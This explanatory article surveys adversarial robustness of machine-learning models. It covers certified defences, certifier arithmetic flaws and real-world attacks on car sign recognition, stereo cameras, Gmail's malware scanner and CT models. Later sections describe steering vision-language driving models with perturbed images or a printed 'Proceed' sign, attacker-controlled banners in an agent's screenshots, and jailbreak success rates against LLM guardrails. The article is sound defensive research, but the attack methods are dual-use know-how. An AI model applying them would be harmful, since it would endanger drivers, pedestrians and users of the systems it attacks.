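The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the leading score and raise the rival score at the same time. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, the gap shrinks most when each of the two scores moves by 1/√2, which narrows it by √2. With a margin of 1.2 and L = 3, the radius is 1.2/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.28.

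It is hard to find a small L that is still valid. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is often larger than necessary. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Together they multiply both numbers by 0.3, but the product of their constants is 9. A certified radius based on 9 would be 30 times smaller than one based on 0.3.

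Developers avoid this waste by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. A penalty in the loss can push them towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A formula can convert unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The optimiser can also be restricted to moving from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this third method in *LipNeXt* to train networks of up to two billion parameters.

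A small constant L does not help if the margins shrink with it. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides both L and the margins by 100, so the radius stays the same. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins, for example by penalising any image whose margin is below √2·L·ε.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

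The method does not suit every design. In a transformer's attention layers, the weights applied to the input depend partly on that same input, so the layers' sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have built substitutes with limited sensitivity, but according to Brau and colleagues nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

### Voting over noisy copies

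Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and returns the class that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

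R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pA is the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

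The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof uses only the fact that the classifier gets 10% of the original cloud wrong, so it must cover the worst case, in which all of those errors lie in the direction of the move. The classifier's boundary is then flat, perpendicular to δ, and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. Moving the cloud by a distance r reduces the correct class's share to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, that share is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64, where the correct class loses its majority.

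No better formula is possible without more information about the classifier, since it might be this worst one. Brau and colleagues also show that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. For any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the noise limits how fast the output can change, as orthogonal layers do in the other approach.

Nobody can compute the shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

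1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and calculate a lower limit on that class's true share, with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in the third step follows from treating every other answer as a single rival class. In the example, sampling error reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time, while prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. However, an attacker can make the classifier abstain by pushing an image to where the vote is nearly tied.

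Hu and colleagues argue that a guarantee that fails up to 0.1% of the time is unsuitable for security, and that lowering the failure rate takes many more copies. They overstate the second point. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, lowering the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, with no extra copies. The computation needed to run so many copies is the more serious objection.

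With noise of σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.95, even if the vote is unanimous. More noise raises this limit but hides the object, so the classifier makes more mistakes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. A second smoothed model picks the noise level, and its choice is certified to stay the same within some radius of the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 to 1.0 by 16–20% relative to earlier methods of this kind, and prediction took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

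### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation starts with the range of every pixel and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the scores. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network answers "A" if s is positive. At x = (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.3. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest score consistent with these intervals is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the answer.

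The answer is nevertheless robust. The score of −0.1 is impossible because it would require x₁ to be 0.5 in the first unit and 0.7 in the second. Interval bounds treat each unit separately even when units share an input, and the resulting error tends to grow with every layer.

A better method records each unit as a linear function of the inputs. Neither unit receives a negative value here, so h₁ − h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The score is therefore 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. This proves that the answer is robust.

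With a budget of 0.14, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, so the second unit may be on or off. The graph of its output, h₂, therefore has a bend, which the method must replace with a straight line above it. This loosens the lower bound on the score to −0.02, which is too low to prove robustness. An exact verifier considers two cases separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.46 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.22. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is robust.

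| Method | Largest budget it can certify in the example |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.075 |
| Linear bounds | 0.133 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 0.15 |

At a budget of 0.15, lowering x₂ to 0.25 brings the score to zero, so splitting finds the exact limit.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 of them may produce about a million. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Verifiers save time by calculating bounds for each case and splitting only those that remain undecided. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting in this way, placed first. The rules allowed up to six hours for each set of problems, which is 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. Verifiers earned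 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result.

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it on a loss calculated from the propagated bounds. Networks trained this way are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, uses a seven-layer convolutional network and checks it with α,β-CROWN.

### How the methods compare

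| | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Randomised smoothing | Bound propagation | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| Cost per image | One pass through the network | Often 10,000 to 100,000 passes | Low for intervals, higher for linear bounds | Minutes or more, and sometimes no answer |
| Tightness | Good only if the network is built for it | Best possible from the vote shares alone | Loose unless training keeps the bounds tight | Exact, given enough time |
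| Guarantee | Certain | High probability | Certain | Certain |

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for the ℓ2 norm. However, methods are not strictly limited to the norms given for them in the table. For example, Lipschitz networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm have the best results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

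### Current certified accuracies

Brau and colleagues decline to rank Lipschitz designs because the best choice depends on the available memory, computing power and target radius. They report that training on synthetic images has raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and that doubling the training set raises it by about five. Hu and colleagues also used synthetic images for their best CIFAR-10 network, but not for ImageNet.

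For smoothing, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise before classification (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). The cleaned images differ somewhat from real ones, so the researchers trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the cleaning work poorly. The ℓ∞ results come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which lists several networks trained with bound propagation. All accuracies are in percent.

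| Images | Radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz | 81.7 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Lipschitz | 55.8 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing | 46.6 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation | 62.7 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation | 35.3 | 52.0 |
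| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz | 41.2 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz | 22.4 | 41.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing | 64 | 79 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | Smoothing | 29 | 68 |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network is much more accurate on unaltered images, but smoothing certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than the Lipschitz network does at 0.42. On ImageNet, smoothing does far better. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% could be off by about ten points in either direction, much less than the gap of over 40 points at a radius of 1.0. Sun and colleagues say that methods whose guarantees hold with certainty scale poorly to large models. Hu and colleagues have now trained very large ones, and certified accuracy kept rising with size, but it is still well below that of smoothing.

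At 8/255, the network's verified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy under attack is 35.7%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so a better verifier could improve this weak result by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Training made the network easy to verify, but also much less accurate. The adversarially trained record model scores about twice as high under AutoAttack at the same budget (73.71%), but its robustness has not been proved.

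### How much a radius covers

The certified radii are small. Cohen and colleagues explain that an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it changes each value by about two thirds of a step. The same is true of a perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture.

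An ℓ2 certificate is little help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel at once. BRONet, a Lipschitz network, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 is 21.0%.

Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. If a grey-scale picture has a sharp black-and-white edge 100 pixels tall, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 100 pixels from one extreme to the other. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 10, more than three times the largest radius in the table. A faint pattern of length 1.0 may matter just as little to a viewer, but it is inside the certified region for many images.

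### When the computer's arithmetic breaks the proof

A proof about a network normally treats its weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. The program that issues the certificates can also contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that an attacker could exploit flaws in earlier certification code. In one demonstration, described by Brau and colleagues, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

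One common flaw comes from estimating the spectral norm with power iteration, the usual method. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the value from above. Tobler and colleagues also wrote a new certifier that calculates with exact fractions, and proved it correct.

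Even that certifier assumes the network itself runs without rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters. For ordinarily trained networks, the false certificates involved radii of about 0.000002 or less, too small to be of practical interest. Murray also searched the test images at the normal radii and found no false certificates.

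The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker could set the network's weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But the usual 32-bit format stores numbers near 1,000,000 only in steps of about 0.06, so adding and then subtracting 1,000,000 destroys small differences. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

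Murray's remedy calculates how much rounding could change the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the margin to cover that as well. It still takes milliseconds per image and, except on CIFAR-10, certifies almost as many images as before. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for developers who certify their own networks, but a real one for anyone relying on certificates for an untrusted supplier's network.

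### Why accept a modest guarantee?

Supporters of certification answer that a small guarantee is worth having because new attacks cannot overturn it. Cohen and colleagues present certified defences as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders, and the record of broken defences supports this view. By contrast, their smoothed ImageNet classifier of 2019 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and seven years of new attacks have given no reason to lower that figure. Later methods have reached 74%.

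However, some defences have lasted without a proof, such as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017, whose reported robust accuracy fell by only about two points under AutoAttack. With a certificate, the user knows from the start that the result will last, without waiting years for attackers to try to break it. Certification currently lowers accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It lowers accuracy much less at small ℓ2 radii, where the Lipschitz network reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or changes of another kind.

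## Do adversarial examples matter for systems in use?

The attacks and certificates described so far assume an attacker who can change every pixel, but only slightly. Few real attackers fit that description. Someone who wants to fool a car can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot edit the image in the car's camera. Someone who sends malware by email can rewrite the file freely, as long as it still runs. How much the small-perturbation results matter in practice depends on what attackers can change and whether they have an easier way to get what they want.

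### From pixels to print

An attacker who prints a pattern cannot control the exact pixel values the model receives, because distance, angle, light, shadows and camera noise all alter them. Fine detail suffers most. When a car is further from a road sign, for example, each pixel in its camera covers a larger part of the sign.

Suppose part of a sign fills four pixels when seen from nearby, and the score for a wrong class gives those pixels weights of 3, −1, 1 and −3. From farther away, the same part fills two pixels, each the average of two of the original four, with weights of 3 and −3. An attacker can make any point on the sign lighter or darker by 0.1, and must raise the score by 0.3 to cause an error.

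| Printed change | Rise in score, near | Rise in score, far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The fine pattern in the upper row is the FGSM step for the near view, but its light and dark points cancel at a distance. The coarser pattern has the highest possible average and causes an error in both views.

Attackers find such patterns with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that also defeats randomised defences. They choose a range of transformations t, such as resizing, rotating and brightening the picture, and maximise the average loss over random draws of t:

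E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ]

An attack that works under many conditions has a weaker effect in any one of them, 0.4 instead of 0.8 in the near view. Printed attacks therefore tend to need larger changes than digital ones.

An adversarial patch is not meant to be invisible. The attacker changes only a small region of the image, but by any amount, and can print the result as a sticker. But NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a guide for developers, warns that a patch optimised for one fixed image would probably fail as a real sticker, because its placement has to be exact to the pixel. It suggests using EOT to make patches less brittle.

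Road signs became the usual test of physical attacks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2017 attack that used whole printed signs to stop a model from detecting them, and a 2018 attack called RP2 that also worked with stickers on real signs. RP2's inventors reported a success rate of 63.5% on the model they designed it for and 18.9% on other models. People could easily see the stickers. Both attacks targeted research models, so neither showed what would happen to a car on the market.

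### Tests on commercial cars

An early study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Wang and colleagues then tested whether such results hold more widely. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands and tried three published attacks that make a sign undetectable. The inventors had not released their code, so the team rebuilt each attack on two public detection models.

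Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign. Three attacks and two public models brought the total to 30 set-ups, and the team drove three times in each.

| Attack | Success on other models, as first reported | Set-ups that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
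| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 set-ups worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model in its inventors' tests, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

Three drives are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The team also drove at 5 miles per hour, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed the camera has many more chances to spot a sign than it would in traffic, so the sign is harder to hide. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they reached that figure by counting all the sales of five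 brands after testing one model from each of four.

The team suggests that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. When the team showed these cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, the cars still responded to it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack prevents detection 90% of the time at each one, the sign stays hidden on only 35% of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If each of ten independent chances has a 10% probability of a false detection, the attack works 65% of the time.

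When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. However, memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on real cars, because the car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition and the car that the attacks fooled had it.

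### Stripes that shift an obstacle

A 2026 study from the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found a weakness in stereo cameras that takes much less skill to exploit. These cameras estimate depth from two images taken side by side. A nearby object shifts further between the images than a distant one, and an object's depth is a constant divided by its shift. The software finds the shift by searching one image for the best match to a patch of the other.

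Repeating patterns make this ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as a matching cost C that is almost the same at regular intervals:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

Here d is the shift, s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels and n is any whole number. Suppose the constant is 100, so an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the object carries stripes 5 pixels apart, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match just as well, and the software may place it at 20 or 6.7 metres.

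Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras. On the ZED2 camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer, though typical shifts were smaller. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

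In the driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), which adds that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. DepthVanish found plain repetition much less effective in a small patch, where the model estimated the distance to an object 7 metres away as 7.1 metres, and concluded that small patches need a more carefully designed pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) avoids this problem by covering a whole vehicle with an optimised texture that blends it into the background. The texture worked under varied light, weather and viewpoints, and made a complete driving system miss obstacles.

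The striped pattern hardly fits the small-perturbation model, because it is easy to see, was designed without gradients, and also fools algorithms that involve no training. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida study, points out that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The team's defence therefore targets the cause of the error, using similarity scores to detect when several matches are about equally good and suppressing the false depth.

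### Files that must still run

A spammer or malware author has no reason to stay close to an original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes spam images that senders draw from scratch to get past filters, so there is no unaltered image to measure a perturbation from. Malware authors already produce many variants by encrypting the harmful part and changing the code that unpacks it.

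In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware scanner with Google's permission. Gmail first checks an attachment for known signs of malware. A neural network called Magika then identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that is not designed to find malware in PDFs, so the attacker can avoid the hard task of fooling the PDF scanner.

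Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the team had full white-box access. The attack uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement bytes, tries some of them, and keeps the best. It cannot take a tiny step along the gradient because a byte has only 256 possible values. The team fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of the 1,536 bytes that the attacked version reads from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

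The 90% refers to Magika alone. The team also evaded the whole Gmail pipeline as a proof of concept, but this was not their main measure of success. They then developed a defended version of Magika, which Google has deployed. An attacker with considerable resources must change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. That attacker doesn't know the new model's parameters, so part of the improvement comes from secrecy rather than a more robust model.

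Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes only as a sign of how hard the attack is. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so a file with 1,000 altered bytes is no more suspicious than one with ten. A certificate that covers ten changed bytes would therefore give little protection against an attacker who can alter 1,000 and still have working malware.

### Images from a scanner

Medical images fit the small-change model better in one respect, because a doctor may look at the same image as the diagnosis software and would notice a large change. But the attacker has to access the image between the scanner and the software, and someone with that access could often alter the software or the patient's record instead.

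In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) used attacks to look for weaknesses in their network, not to simulate a malicious attacker. The network helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for computed tomography (CT), a type of X-ray scan. It examines scans of a plastic test object containing small cylinders, rates from 0 to 3 how confident a person would be that a cylinder is present, and marks where it is. The team had 30,000 such images and full access to the network, and could change every pixel after the scanner had produced the image.

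| Attack | Task | Success before adversarial training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, strongest effect | Rating | about 75% | about 60% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, ℓ2 | Rating | 52% | 7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, ℓ2 | Location | 55% | 13% |

The 13% comes from a network trained against attacks on both tasks. It found cylinders about as well as the original network, so in this case robustness did not reduce accuracy. FGSM almost never worked on it when ε was below about 0.01 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and was most effective when ε was around 0.1.

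The figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack call for more caution. The attack does not limit the perturbation's size, so it should nearly always fool an undefended network, as it did on handwritten digits. Its 52% success rate here suggests that it often got stuck, probably because the network produces a single confidence value, which the team had to convert into four artificial class scores for the attack. The fall to 7% may then partly reflect an attack that had become even less effective. Balli and colleagues did not test PGD or an adaptive attack, which would have settled the matter.

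They also hope that adversarial training will help the network handle images from other scanners. That would be more useful to a hospital than protection from an attacker with access to every pixel, but all the images in their study came from one scanner, so they could not test this.

### Text, and models that also see

A pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing, but a word can't be changed by a similarly small amount. Counting the changed words doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "no" from "the scan shows no tumour" reverses its meaning, whereas "there is no sign of a tumour in these images" changes most of the words and keeps the meaning. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how an attacker should adjust them. But the adjusted numbers rarely correspond to a real word, so the attacker has to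 search among whole replacements, as Nasr and colleagues did with bytes.

A model that accepts images as well as text gives the attacker a continuous input again. NVIDIA demonstrated this on PaliGemma 2, an open model that converts a picture into the same kind of internal units as words and processes both together. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the fixed question was whether to stop or go. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the picture but not the question. PGD raised the score of "go" relative to that of "stop":

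| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "Stop", by about 4 to 1 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "Go", by about 66 to 1 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "Go", by about 3,400 to 1 |

NVIDIA also made PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", which a developer who expected "stop" or "go" might not have planned for. An ordinary traffic-light classifier could only have confused one permitted answer with another, but with PaliGemma 2 the rest of the system has to handle answers outside the expected set.

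This result comes from one picture and one model, so it shows that the old attack still works on a new kind of system but not how often. The attack is also easier to use on a screen than on a road. An AI agent that operates a computer may see a banner advertisement in its screenshots, and whoever supplies the advertisement controls those pixels exactly. Light and viewing angle, which spoil a printed patch, don't affect a screenshot.

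Physical attackers may not need hidden patterns against such models. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a readable sign with the word "Proceed" directed a driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The attack failed with black letters on neon green but worked with yellow letters on a darker green. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* gives a success rate of 81.8% for the driving tests and stresses that the researchers tested general-purpose models, not the systems in production cars.

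The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that language models' safeguards against giving harmful answers became more resistant to attack during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

### A proof about guardrails

NIST announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. A guardrail is a rule or program that keeps an AI system from doing something its developer has prohibited, and a prompt is the user's input. The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

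The argument assumes a finite number of guardrails, while language offers effectively unlimited ways to disguise a prohibited request. Vassilev's 2025 preprint of the paper adds that a guardrail works like a proof checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The main version of the argument also allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length.

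The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". This is true of some prohibited prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many short programs. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prohibited prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that the checker verified, and output the prompt. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to store if n is a million. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement, so the checker cannot verify it for any prohibited prompt.

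That statement is about how briefly a prompt can be described, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail could block the prompt without proving the statement. A system that blocks everything also has a finite set of rules and lets no prohibited prompt through, although it is useless. To show that some harmful prompt must always succeed, the argument would need to connect the unprovable statement to the guardrail's decision and assume that the system must answer legitimate requests.

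NIST's practical advice does not depend on that step. It recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, continually updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The proof does not provide attackers with a method for finding such exploits.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

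Gilmer and colleagues made the best-known case that research on small perturbations had little to do with security. They sorted attackers by which inputs they are allowed to give a model and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| An altered copy with the same content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a screen |
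| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | An object or image to unlock a stolen phone |

A pirate trying to get a match past a copyright filter doesn't need an invisible change, because viewers don't mind an obvious border around the picture. Similarly, the attacker in the usual stop-sign example doesn't need an adversarial perturbation to make cars miss the sign. Knocking it over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs over.

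Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone who can choose the input submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on such images. Robustness to small changes also did not extend to larger ones. The team altered only the background around each digit, and the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell to zero. When they drew random lines across the digits instead, they typically needed six attempts to find an error.

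Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether they transfer to other models. FGSM produces only a tiny fraction of possible images, but most undefended models reliably misclassify them. A developer should therefore weight accuracy with and without an attack by how often attacks will occur.

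Whether a robust model makes fewer errors overall depends on how many images attackers alter. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network of 2017 was 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one without an attack and 42.3 points more accurate under PGD. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the images. For the record model of 2024, which loses much less accuracy on unaltered images, the break-even point is about 2%. The objection that robust models do more harm than good has become weaker since 2018, although both break-even points assume that attackers keep within the budget of 8/255.

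Defenders of the small-change test also treat it as a minimum standard. If an attacker may make any change that preserves the content, that includes small changes, so the model's accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than its accuracy against small changes. A model that fails the test will therefore also fail against the stronger attacker, although passing proves little. This reasoning does not cover an attacker who uses a sticker, which can change part of an image a great deal but cannot adjust every pixel. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm limits as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best solutions so far have not carried over.

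The test is easier to justify as a way to find errors. It gives a developer a precise definition of failure, since a change that no one can see should not alter the answer. Balli and colleagues used it this way for a CT network that nobody is known to have attacked. But the depth error caused by stripes shows that serious failures also occur outside the norm limits, and a developer who tests only within those limits will miss them.

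Later studies of practice mostly support Gilmer and colleagues' account of what attackers do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and noted that attackers have other methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a group from industry and universities, led by Giovanni Apruzzese, could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, which the group's paper states in its title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for systems that detect intruders on a network. Attackers of these systems see neither the model nor its outputs, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so changing one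 alone may be impossible. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks have very seldom caused harm in practice, usually because something else is easier. Gmail is the best counterexample. The gradient attack was easier there because it avoided the specialised scanner and Google had published the model. Even so, the attackers were researchers, and the attack's danger did not come from how few bytes it changed. Lack of expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle to such attacks, since AI agents can now design some of them.

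Incident records cannot fully establish how common these attacks are. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from journalists, users and researchers. Someone may report a car that brakes for no reason, but when a malicious file gets past a scanner, often nobody knows that a model made a mistake. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that gradient attacks have not been a common cause of visible harm, but weaker evidence that criminals never use them.
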